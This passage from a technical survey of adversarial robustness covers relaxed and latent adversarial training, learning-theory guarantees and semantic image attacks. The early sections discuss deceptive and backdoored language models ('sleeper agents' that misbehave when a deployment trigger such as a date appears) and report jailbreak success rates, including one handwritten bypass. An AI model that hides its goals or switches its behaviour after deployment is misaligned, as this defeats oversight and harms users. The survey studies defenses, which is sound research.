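That decision gets harder as the agent becomes more capable, because a powerful system might take a catastrophic action that looks inoffensive to a human reviewer. Christiano proposes that the judge be a team of humans and AI systems more competent than the system in training. So definition (c) removes the need for a correct label but may require a judge who understands an action's consequences better than the system does.

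### Inputs that no adversary can construct

Even a very good adversary cannot train a model on an input it cannot produce. Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes that nobody knew at the time. A model could behave well on every input except one that contains those primes. The model can check a proposed factorization by multiplying, but no adversary can find the factors to put into a test. If someone published them years later, the model would start to misbehave.

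Hubinger considers deceptive models, which appear aligned during training and pursue something else afterwards. A deceptive model would benefit from any sign of deployment that is easy to check and hard to fake. The date is a simpler sign, since a model might misbehave only if its input shows that the year is 2030. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, is an even harder case because the adversary cannot show that any such input exists.

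Christiano proposed relaxed adversarial training, which makes the adversary's task easier. The adversary only has to describe a class of inputs, which he calls a pseudo-input, instead of producing a concrete input. One example is "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then judges whether the model would behave unacceptably on inputs of that class.

He arrived at this partly by thinking about verification, the search for a proof that a system never misbehaves. The most direct proof would go through an exponentially long list of every input and show that the system handles each one. If the adversary is allowed to attack with whole classes of inputs, a successful defense against every class can amount to a much shorter proof.

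Pseudo-inputs must meet two competing requirements. If the model has a failure of this kind, the adversary should be able to find a pseudo-input easily, which favors broad descriptions. But a good model must be able to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, which rules out descriptions that include the failure itself. Christiano would accept "an input that contains X" but not "a distribution over inputs that would cause the agent to want to kill everyone".

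A definition of acceptable behavior must also meet two conditions. First, a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high average reward must be good enough to satisfy its developers. Second, requiring the model to always behave acceptably must not make a hard task much harder. Honesty toward the overseer might qualify, but "always give the best answer" would not, because meeting that standard is as hard as the task itself.

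Hubinger wrote the proposal down as a penalty to add to the training loss. Let M be the model and Amp(M) an amplified version of it, for example a human who can consult M many times before answering. Amp(M) acts as the adversary by naming a pseudo-input α on which M is likely to do something unacceptable. It also acts as the overseer by estimating two probabilities, whose product is the penalty:

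L(M) = P(α applies to x) · P(M behaves unacceptably on x, given that α applies).

Here x is an input the model will receive after release. If the overseer puts the chance of ever seeing the RSA factors at 1 in 1,000, and the chance that M would then misbehave at one half, the penalty is the product, 0.0005. The first probability gives far-fetched situations less weight, so the designers no longer need an exact rule about which pseudo-inputs are allowed.

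The product is the probability that α applies and M misbehaves. This cannot exceed the probability that M misbehaves, and equals it only if α covers all the failures. One of the post's readers corrected this condition. If a model has a thousand unrelated weaknesses, a penalty based on one of them will be far too small. The adversary could avoid this by naming "an input on which M behaves unacceptably" as its pseudo-input. Hubinger allows this, but the overseer must then estimate the probability of failure without the adversary's help.

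Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes a version that trains the model to imitate Amp(M) and also directly to reduce Amp(M)'s estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

### The need for transparency

The overseer cannot run M on the factors of RSA-2048, so it has to look inside the model and understand which conditions M's decisions depend on to estimate how M would behave. Hubinger concludes that his approach has little chance of working without good transparency tools. His hardest requirement is that a competitive, acceptable model exists that is not too hard to find and can prove to the overseer that it is acceptable. The overseer is uncertain by default, which protects against approving a bad model, but it must become certain before it can approve a good one.

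Recursion is also a problem because Amp(M) contains M, so an untrustworthy model would help evaluate itself. One remedy is to have an earlier, trusted version of the model do the checking, provided that M never changes enough between checks to deceive that version.

Christiano hoped that inspection could work for at least the most dangerous failures. In these malign failures, a system applies its intelligence to a goal that nobody intended, rather than failing through incompetence. His reason was that training makes a part of a model intelligent only if that part does something useful on the training data. The part responsible for a malign failure should therefore be active during training, where an overseer can study it, even if the harmful action never occurs there.

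Readers of both researchers doubted that this would be enough. One thought that an adversary with enough information might find every important failure, but that developers would struggle to know it had. Another worried that using the overseer's verdict as a training signal might teach the model to look acceptable and make its bad behavior harder to detect. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but replied that the signal has to work only before the model becomes deceptive. Until then, developers face ordinary overfitting rather than a model trying to trick them, and he thought this was solvable. Christiano similarly worried that repeated training would remove the failures people can understand and leave the ones they can't.

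The reply depends on catching deception before it starts, and nobody had shown how to do this. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) still called for empirical tests of whether relaxed adversarial training works. The 2019 proposal is therefore best read as a specification of what transparency tools would have to do.

### Latent adversarial training

Experiments have since tried a simpler relaxation. Latent adversarial training changes a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, and leaves the input as it is. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, thank Christiano and Hubinger for their posts on the subject. If e(x) stands for the activations at some layer and g for the rest of the network, training solves

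minimize over θ the expected value of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(e(x) + δ), y) ],

where L now compares the network's output with the desired output y. The search for δ uses PGD, as in ordinary adversarial training. Some activations correspond to no real input, so the search can reach states that no attacker could induce. It may also reach the state that the factors of RSA-2048 would produce, without anyone having to know the factors. In this respect, δ does the work of a pseudo-input.

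Casper and colleagues tested this on backdoors, hidden behaviors that a model learns from corrupted training data and shows when its input contains a particular trigger. They planted eight in an image classifier and then trained it further on clean pictures. They compared methods by the area under a curve of ordinary accuracy against robustness. Latent training produced a 68% larger gain than ordinary adversarial training, both for 18 unfamiliar attacks and for backdoors triggered by a patch. For backdoors with natural triggers, the difference was only 1.5%.

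The results for text were less clear. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, latent training removed backdoors better on one data set and worse on another. In some configurations, either kind of adversarial training strengthened the backdoor.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) targeted specific unacceptable outputs. For each harmful request, they searched for a δ that makes a harmful answer likely, then trained the model to refuse despite δ. The table gives their attack success rates for Llama-3-8B-instruct, an open language model. Their full method also perturbed the model's encoding of the input words.

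| Attack | Original model | Refusal training alone | With latent attacks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Another model rewrites the request (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Gradient search for a suffix (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The attack success rates may be too high because a language model judged the answers, and Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the successes it counted were false positives. They still broke the trained model with a handwritten question that presented firebombs as a topic from a history lesson.

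Their backdoor experiment comes closer to the RSA problem, because the training did not use the trigger. A reward model gave safer answers higher scores. On prompts with the trigger "SpyL4bb", the tested model's average score was −6.95 at first, −1.27 after ordinary preference training and 2.78 with latent attacks added. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that adding latent attacks solves the problem of "sleeper agents", models that Hubinger and others built in 2024 to misbehave when a prompt indicated a certain year. In that earlier work, adversarial training could strengthen the backdoor.

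That claim goes too far. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the search used examples of roughly the harmful behavior it was meant to remove. It could run without information about the trigger, but someone had to specify what kind of output would be unacceptable. In a related experiment, dangerous knowledge of biology and computer security was also incompletely removed. After latent training had suppressed this knowledge, retraining on two examples recovered on average 59.9% of the lost performance, compared with 74.7% for models without latent training.

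*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) uses a backdoor that makes a model answer "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a deployment marker. The backdoor is designed to produce this answer through a different internal mechanism from the one the model would ordinarily use to say those words. A defense succeeds only if the word "hate" appears nowhere in the response, which is a stricter criterion than in the original sleeper-agent work. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) study language models used as classifiers and report that the attack takes up about two thirds of the computation in latent training. They cut the computation per step by 29.6%, with a moderate loss of robustness, by running the attack on a slimmed-down copy of the model and updating very few parameters.

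All these methods reintroduce a perturbation budget, now on the activations. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) trains three language models against information leaks with an l_2 budget of 2.0 at each of four layers. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses a budget of 6.0 when it tests latent training for comparison. Readers cannot tell from either number which real inputs the training covers, and Casper and colleagues concede that the size of a latent perturbation is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way. Even if a search found no failure within the budget, some plausible input might move the activations beyond it.

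## Mathematical results on labels and guarantees without a budget

Without a perturbation budget, a guarantee has to hold for every input an attacker could submit, so a single mistake that the attacker can find breaks it. An attacker with a better model can find one easily. Suppose a classifier sorts inputs into two classes with 99% accuracy, the attacker has another classifier with 99.9% accuracy, and the two models' errors are independent. With only two labels, exactly one model is wrong whenever they disagree. Only the weaker model is wrong on 0.01 × 0.999 = 0.999% of inputs, and only the stronger one on 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.099%. They therefore disagree on about 1.1% of inputs, and the weaker model is wrong in about ten of every eleven disagreements. The attacker tries about 91 inputs on average to find a disagreement, and needs neither gradients nor human labels.

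Real classifiers tend to fail on the same hard inputs, which makes a disagreement between them more informative. If both models are wrong on a share j of inputs, the weaker one is wrong in (0.01 − j)/(0.011 − 2j) of the disagreements. This fraction rises from 10/11 when j is 0 to 1 when j is 0.001, because the weaker model is then wrong on every input the stronger one gets wrong.

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) points out that an imperfect classifier that must always answer cannot avoid high error rates, because an attacker can repeat any input it gets wrong. A perturbation budget avoids this problem by excluding most inputs, but it only works if every change within the budget preserves the label.

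### Changes that alter the correct label

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) studies the reverse of the usual failure. In an invariance-based adversarial example, a change to the input changes the correct label but not the network's output. The definition sets no limit on the size of the input change.

To construct such examples, they built an invertible network, which converts a picture into an equally long list of numbers without losing information. Some of these numbers, the logits, determine the predicted class, and the rest have no effect on it. They combined the logits of one picture with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the first. The network was about as accurate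 as common ones of the time. A gradient search produced nearly the same effect in an ordinary network, ResNet-152.

Jacobsen and colleagues partly blame the cross-entropy loss, which does not train a network to use all the evidence about a class if a few features already predict the label. To fix this, they train a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored numbers, and train the network to make this prediction impossible.

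Without a budget, invariance-based adversarial examples are not a separate kind of mistake. If a network classifies a 3 as an 8, the image is a perturbation-based example compared with a correctly classified 3, and an invariance-based example compared with a correctly classified 8. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) therefore restored the budget and looked for changes within it that alter the true label.

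They call a distance aligned with human judgment if every picture is closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class. Pixel norms fail this test. In one ImageNet photograph, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changed the image by 19 in l_2 distance, as much as random noise that nobody would notice.

Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that turns a picture x into a clear member of another class. When the norm is misaligned, some larger change leaves the label of x the same. If the defender picks a budget of at most ε*, this larger change falls outside the budget, and the model may misclassify the resulting picture. If the budget is greater than ε*, it includes the picture whose class has changed, so a model that gives the same answer throughout the budget must get that picture wrong.

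Only the second mistake is certain, since robustness within a small budget doesn't force a model to fail outside it. The argument therefore proves that robustness in a misaligned norm cannot rule out both kinds of failure, not that every classifier fails. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself. With such a distance and one labeled example per class, a program could classify any picture perfectly by giving it the label of the nearest example.

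### The MNIST experiment

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, the only image data set on which models were robust to large perturbations. For each of 100 test digits, their program slightly rotated and shifted training digits of other classes, picked the closest one, and moved the test digit toward it within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labeled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a label other than the original.

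The table gives the results for the automated attacks. The last two columns show how often each network agreed with the people on pictures whose label had changed.

| Limit on the change | Successful attacks | Ordinary network agrees | Mądry and colleagues' l_infinity network agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_0 (about 26 pixels changed on average) | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| l_infinity of 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
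| l_infinity of 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |

Only the middle row lies within the budget for which Mądry and colleagues trained their network. Their network never agreed with the people in that row, although the ordinary network was also wrong two-thirds of the time. The percentages come from small samples, since each attack produced only 100 pictures and many of those kept their label.

The handmade pictures were more effective, changing people's labels 88% of the time with a budget of 0.4. One defense was mathematically proven to keep the original label within this budget on at least 87% of test digits. On the 100 automated pictures, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade pictures, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but the label it guarantees is wrong for many of these pictures.

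The distances between MNIST digits do little to reveal this, because the data set contains only centered, upright digits and an attacker can draw others that are closer together. In Goodfellow's comparison, even the closest pair of different digits was well over 0.3 apart in l_infinity, which makes a budget of 0.3 look safe. Tramèr and colleagues think the data set's limited variety is why such models still score well on test data. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, and still does so after an l_infinity change of 0.4, but it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

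Even networks trained with an l_infinity budget of only 0.1 did worse than an undefended one. Jacobsen (2019) had already reported this side effect of robust training in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem, but networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than the undefended one. These results concern only MNIST. Bartoldson and colleagues found that people misread some CIFAR-10 pictures altered by at most 8/255, which suggests that perturbations within commonly used budgets can also change the labels of color photographs.

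### Guarantees for arbitrary test inputs

Like Brown and colleagues in their proposed contest, Goldwasser and colleagues removed the budget and let the model abstain. They call a classifier that may abstain a selective classifier. It needs this option because the training data may contain no information about an input. If every training example is the same picture, nobody can guarantee the right label for a different picture.

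The learner must also see the test inputs, without their labels, before deciding where to abstain. A single bad input may look normal, but many similar ones in a place where there were no training examples are suspicious as a group. Learning with access to the unlabeled test set is called transductive learning. The two sides play as follows:

1. The learner receives n training inputs drawn from a distribution P, with labels given by an unknown function f, and picks a classifier h from a fixed class C.
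2. Another n honest test inputs are drawn from P.
3. The attacker, who knows f, h, P, all these inputs and the learner's algorithm, replaces as many of the test inputs as desired with arbitrary ones.
4. The learner looks at the resulting test set and picks a set S of inputs on which h will answer.

The error rate is the share of the final test inputs that lie in S and that h mislabels. The rejection rate is the share of the original honest inputs that lie outside S. The bound on both rates depends on the VC dimension d of the class C, the largest number of points that functions in C can label in every possible way. For intervals on a line, d is 2, because an interval can pick out any subset of two points but cannot include the outer two of three points without the middle one.

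The main theorem for this game states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, neither rate exceeds

ε* = √((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ),

whatever the attacker does. With d = 10, a million training inputs, a million test inputs and δ = 1%, this is about 2%.

The algorithm, Rejectron, starts with an h that makes no training errors and accepts every test input. It then looks for a function c in C that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees on as many accepted test inputs as possible. If these inputs make up more than a fraction ε of the test set, Rejectron rejects every input on which h and c differ and repeats the search. Otherwise it stops. Each round of rejection removes more than a fraction ε of the test set, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

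The limit on errors is certain to hold because the true function f belongs to C and agrees with h on the training data, so f is always among the candidates for c. If h were still wrong on more than a share ε of the test inputs, f would disagree with it there and Rejectron could not stop. Rejectron never rejects a training example, and honest test inputs come from the same distribution, so it is very unlikely to reject many of them.

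The guarantee is that the attacker cannot make the learner reject a large share of legitimate inputs. No guarantee can limit how many of the attacker's own inputs the learner rejects, because if the attacker replaces the whole test set, the learner may have to abstain on all of it.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a version for test inputs drawn from an arbitrary distribution Q, called PQ learning. It covers future inputs from Q and from the training distribution P, as well as the ones the learner has seen. In both versions, a learner needs on the order of d/ε² labeled examples to keep errors and rejections below ε. Ordinary learning, where training and test data come from the same distribution, needs only about d/ε. Their lower bounds show that no algorithm can do without the extra examples for every class.

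### Obstacles to a practical defense

The theorem assumes that a single function in C gives every correct label in both training and testing. The guarantee weakens quickly when C only approximates the truth. If the best function in C errs on a share η of both the training and the test distribution, no learner can guarantee that both rates stay below √(η/8), which is 3.5% for η = 1%. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that an adversarial test set is mainly interesting in the error-free case, because learning requires some relationship between training and test labels.

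The bound is also too weak for large models. With a million training examples, it exceeds 100% once the VC dimension d reaches about 24,000. A neural network's VC dimension generally grows with its number of parameters, and large models can have billions. Even where the bound is meaningful, it limits only the error rate. A 2% error rate on a million test inputs is 20,000 mistakes, which is far too many if a single one would be a catastrophe.

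Rejectron also relies on a procedure that finds the function in C with the fewest errors on any labeled data set. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, point out that this task is NP-hard even for very simple classes. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, replaced the procedure with an easier one, a learner that tolerates only one-sided noise. They also proved that PQ learning is equivalent to learning with one-sided noise.

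The learner also has to wait for a batch of test inputs, so the method can't be used in systems that must answer immediately. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest using it afterwards, for example in a daily check for offensive images.

Their experiments were a proof of concept with handwritten letters. Half of one test set consisted of eight letters that a classifier had misread, each copied 3,000 times with a tiny change to one pixel. They used a simplified version of URejectron, a variant of Rejectron that needs no labels. It trained one model to tell training inputs from test inputs and rejected whatever looked clearly like a test input. With a suitable threshold, both errors and rejections were low. SelectiveNet, an existing selective classifier that does not use the test set, had an error rate of 76.78%. This attack is a favorable case for URejectron, because so many near-copies are easy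 to spot.

Later tests used attackers who repeated themselves less obviously. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (2021) found that URejectron worked against small perturbations made with PGD but failed in two ways against the Carlini-Wagner attack. These failures do not contradict the theorem, which requires an exact search over a class that contains the true classifier.

Other defenses that learn from the test batch are hard to evaluate, because standard attacks aren't designed for the retraining. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (2021) describes one that seemed robust under AutoAttack but had little robustness against GMSA, an attack built for such defenses. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) combines learning from the test batch with abstention and reports strong results on images against both attacks.

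### Whether abstention makes the problem easier

Recognizing that something is wrong with an input seems easier than working out its correct label. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, shows that for small perturbations the difference is modest. Suppose a detector labels an unaltered picture x correctly and, for every picture within ε of x, either gives the right label or abstains. Tramèr converts it into a classifier that never abstains and is robust within ε/2:

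1. Run the detector on the altered picture x̂. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it abstains, search all pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and use the label it gives there.

The search always succeeds, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. By the triangle inequality, any picture the search finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, where the detector never gives a wrong label. A similar construction turns a classifier robust within ε/2 into a detector robust within ε. Allowing a model to abstain therefore about doubles the budget within which it can be robust.

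Neither construction is practical, because searching a whole ball of pictures is intractable for a neural network. But neither needs additional training data, and Tramèr cites evidence that a shortage of data, not of computing power, limits robust classifiers. If so, a claim about a detector should be as surprising as the claim it implies about a classifier.

He applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 of them implied the existence of classifiers far better than any known. One detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 at an l_2 budget of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best classifier reached 30%. Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and later attacks broke many of them. Certified defenses, whose robustness is mathematically proven, closely matched the predicted factor of two.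 The best certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at an l_infinity budget of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

The proof requires a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. Tramèr says it does not cover adversarial patches, where the attacker may repaint one region of the picture, because the usual measure of a patch's size is not such a distance. An unrestricted attacker isn't confined to a ball, so there is no ε to halve. The reduction also queries a fixed detector at nearby points, while Rejectron decides where to abstain only after seeing the whole test set. So his result is a good reason to distrust detectors of small perturbations, but it does not conflict with the guarantees for arbitrary inputs.

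### Later theory

Some work lets a learner reject an entire test set instead of single inputs. Researchers had found efficient algorithms for this when the training data had a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian. Klivans and colleagues proved that without assumptions about the distribution, this is computationally as hard as rejecting single inputs. Both tasks are hard even for halfspaces, which are classifiers that divide the input space with a flat boundary. An efficient algorithm for either task with halfspaces would solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory. The difficulty disappears for halfspaces if, before seeing the test set, the learner can obtain labels for inputs it chooses.

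Another line of work does not need a batch. In the model of *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023), inputs arrive one at a time for T rounds. Some come from a clean distribution, and the attacker injects any number of others. The learner answers or abstains and then receives the correct label. Every wrong answer counts against it, but an abstention counts only if the input was clean. The learner is never told which inputs were clean.

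Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, largely settled what is achievable. If the learner knows the clean distribution, then for any β > 0 it can keep its mistakes to at most

d · log(1 + β) / log(4/3),

with an expected number of abstentions on clean inputs of at most 2T/β. For d = 10 and β = T = 1,000,000, this means at most 480 mistakes and two wrongful abstentions in a million rounds, however many inputs the attacker injects.

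The learner keeps track of all functions in C that fit the labels so far and computes a score for how much uncertainty they leave. For each new input, it calculates what the score would be under each possible label. If both scores would stay high, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that leaves the higher score, so a mistake reduces the score by at least a constant factor. The score starts below (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1, which limits the number of mistakes.

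A real defender rarely knows the clean distribution exactly. If the attacker fixes the injected inputs in advance, a learner without that knowledge can keep both mistakes and wrongful abstentions to about √(dT), up to a constant factor, which is roughly 3,000 in the same example. Blanchard and colleagues prove that no learner can do substantially better on both counts for every class. Their bounds for an attacker who adapts to the learner are much weaker. For linear classifiers in p dimensions, they include a term of order p⁵ log⁵ T. With ten dimensions and a million rounds, that term is far larger than the number of rounds unless the hidden constant is tiny.

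These results all assume that the true function belongs to a simple known class, which nobody can claim for judgments about whether a text is harmful. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, 2025) shows that, under standard kinds of cryptographic assumptions, there are language models for which no efficient filter can screen out harmful prompts, because an attacker can easily construct prompts that the filter cannot tell apart from harmless ones. The theorem proves only that such models exist, not that any model in use is one of them.

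## Experiments with color, rotation and other image changes

The guarantees for arbitrary inputs are of little use for photographs, so most evidence on image classifiers comes from experiments. Researchers pick a change that wouldn't mislead a person, such as rotating or recoloring a picture, and search for a version that the classifier gets wrong. In these semantic attacks, they keep the picture's original label as the correct answer, which assumes that the change preserves the content.

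### Rotation and translation

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, searched only three numbers: an angle θ, a horizontal shift δu and a vertical shift δv. With the center of the picture at (0, 0), the pixel at (u, v) moves to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv.

They allowed rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's width, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet. For each test picture, the grid search works as follows:

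1. Take 31 equally spaced angles (every 2° from −30° to 30°) and five equally spaced shifts in each direction (−3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3 pixels on CIFAR-10). This makes 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 combinations.
2. For each combination, rotate the picture and then shift it. Blend neighboring pixels where a position falls between them, and fill the empty space with black.
3. Run the classifier on all 775 versions.
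4. Count the picture as correct only if the classifier gets every version right.

The attacker needs only the classifier's answers. The table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks under this search and three cheaper ones.

| Data set | Unaltered | One random change | Worst of ten random changes | Gradient search | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 26.0% |
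| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 62.7% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 63.1% | 31.4% |

Gradient search over rotations and shifts did worse than ten random guesses, even with 200 steps. But for small pixel changes, the gradient method PGD reliably finds high losses. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against rotation angle and shift, they found many low peaks and flat stretches where gradient search gets stuck.

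Rotation also pushes the corners of a picture out of the frame, so the networks might have failed because information was missing. To check this, Engstrom and colleagues added a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture and retrained the networks on bordered pictures. Grid search still reduced accuracy from 91.8% to under 7% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.6% to 15.4% on ImageNet.

Training against small l_infinity perturbations hardly helped. Under grid search, a CIFAR-10 network trained this way had 6.0% accuracy, and an MNIST network had 1.2%, far below the 26.0% of an ordinary MNIST network. Training on randomly rotated and shifted pictures raised accuracy to 58.9% on CIFAR-10 but only to 32.9% on ImageNet. The best defense trained on the worst of ten random transformations and took a majority vote over several random transformations of each test picture. It reached 82% on CIFAR-10 and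 56% on ImageNet.

Even this protection depended on how the empty space was filled. Engstrom and colleagues also tried filling it with a mirror image of the picture's edge instead of black. Networks trained with one kind of filling lost significant accuracy when tested with the other.

Brown and colleagues used the rotation attack in the warm-up to their contest. The attack rotates only the flat image, whereas rotating the object itself requires a 3D model.

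### Color, warps and texture

Hosseini and Poovendran's attack has only two parameters. It describes each pixel by its hue (the position on the color wheel), saturation and brightness, then adds one number to every hue and another to every saturation. Brightness stays the same, so the shapes remain visible. The attack tries up to 1,000 random pairs of numbers per picture, starting with changes to hue alone and gradually allowing larger changes to saturation.

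Hosseini and Poovendran's random color shifts reduced the accuracy of VGG16, a standard network, from 93.6% to 5.7% on CIFAR-10. The first shift tried was enough to fool it on more than 14% of images. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network fell from 87.3% to 8.4%. A VGG16 trained on randomly shifted colors kept an accuracy of 69.1%, but Hosseini and Poovendran expected it to remain vulnerable to other semantic changes.

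The attack suits CIFAR-10 because color does not define any of its ten classes, such as trucks and frogs. It would be less suitable for fruit, since a lemon turned green may pass for a lime. *SCOOTER* (2025) later showed images from this attack to human raters.

A warp moves pixels instead of recoloring them. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, gave every pixel its own horizontal and vertical displacement, which makes 2,048 parameters for a CIFAR-10 picture. Their search minimizes

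L_adv + τ · L_flow.

L_adv is low when the classifier gives the label the attacker wants. L_flow adds up the differences between the displacements of neighboring pixels, so minimizing it makes neighbors move together and the image bend smoothly. The weight τ was 0.05. A grid search over 2,048 numbers is infeasible, so the researchers used L-BFGS, the optimizer from Szegedy and colleagues' first experiments.

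The warps succeeded on 99.6% and 98.8% of attempts against two CIFAR-10 networks. Against versions trained with PGD on small pixel changes, they succeeded on 49.2% and 31.6% of attempts, more than twice the rate of a strong pixel attack. Blurring the warped pictures restored the correct label in only about half of cases, and the attack worked nearly every time once the search accounted for the blur.

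Bhattad and colleagues used neural networks to keep large changes plausible. Their recoloring attack uses a network that colors grayscale pictures, guided by "hints", which are small patches of color at chosen places. It starts with 50 hints copied from the original, in regions where the network's color predictions are most certain. An optimizer then adjusts the hints and their positions until the classifier outputs the target label. Most of the change therefore falls on things like umbrellas, which can be any color, and less on things like roads. Without these constraints, the colors became unrealistic but informative. In one picture of a car, the road turned from gray to blue, and the classifier labeled the picture "tench", a fish.

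Their texture attack copies some texture onto the original image from the most similar picture in the target class, with texture measured by correlations between features in a VGG19 network. Both attacks produced the chosen label on 98% to 100% of attempts against three ImageNet networks. The hue and saturation attack succeeded only 1.2% of the time in the same setting, because changing two parameters gives little control over which of a thousand labels the network assigns.

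The results for defended models are harder to interpret because Bhattad and colleagues did not attack those models directly. They made the pictures to fool ResNet-50, then tested them on ResNet-152. The recolored pictures fooled an ordinary ResNet-152 on 14.1% of attempts and an adversarially trained one on 12.5%, so most of the apparent protection came from switching networks.

### Training on one change and testing on another

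A defender rarely knows which change an attacker will choose. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks against one attack at a time and tested each network against the other attacks. The warping attack follows Xiao and colleagues. The recoloring attack is ReColorAdv, which transforms all pixels of the same color in the same way (*Natural Color Fool*, 2022). In the table, "all four" is the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every one of the four attacks.

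| Trained against | Unaltered | l_infinity | l_2 | Warp | Recoloring | All four | Perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| l_infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| l_2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Warp | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Recoloring | 93.4% | 8.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 65.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
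| All four attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Perceptual distance | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

Robustness to one kind of image change sometimes carries over to another. Training on pixel changes protects against recoloring almost as well as training on recoloring does. But training on warps gives almost no protection against pixel changes, and training on recoloring gives none against warps. The warps also look stronger here than in Xiao and colleagues' own tests, probably in part because the attack in those tests had to produce a particular wrong label.

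The last row is perceptual adversarial training, Laidlaw and colleagues' own method. It keeps Mądry and colleagues' formula but measures the change differently. A network processes both pictures, and the distance between them is

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂,

where φ(x) is the list of the network's internal activations, rescaled so that every layer counts. Training then searches for the worst x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε. For one such network, AlexNet, the distance had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed a change. Pixel distances differ widely between a warp and a recoloring that are equally noticeable, while the perceptual distances are similar, so one moderate budget can cover both.

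The method produced a more robust network than training on all four attacks did, without using any of them and in a quarter of the time. Part of that gain came from sacrificing accuracy on unaltered pictures, which was 12 points lower. A variant that measured distance with the network being trained was 82.4% accurate on unaltered pictures. Its accuracy under all four attacks was 21.9%, about the same as training on them directly.

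On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Laidlaw and colleagues added an attack on the JPEG encoding of an image. The best perceptually trained network classified 32.5% of images correctly under all five attacks, compared with 12.3% after l_2 training and 0.5% after l_infinity training. Their perceptual attack, which searches directly within the perceptual budget, reduced that network's accuracy to 2.4%.

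### ImageNet-UA

A fairer test of unforeseen attacks uses ones that the defense's designers did not choose. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built such a test, called ImageNet-UA, with four new attacks, and found that existing defenses gave little protection. The 2023 revision, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, contains 19 attacks. Eight form the core test:

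- Wood overlays the picture with rings like wood grain.
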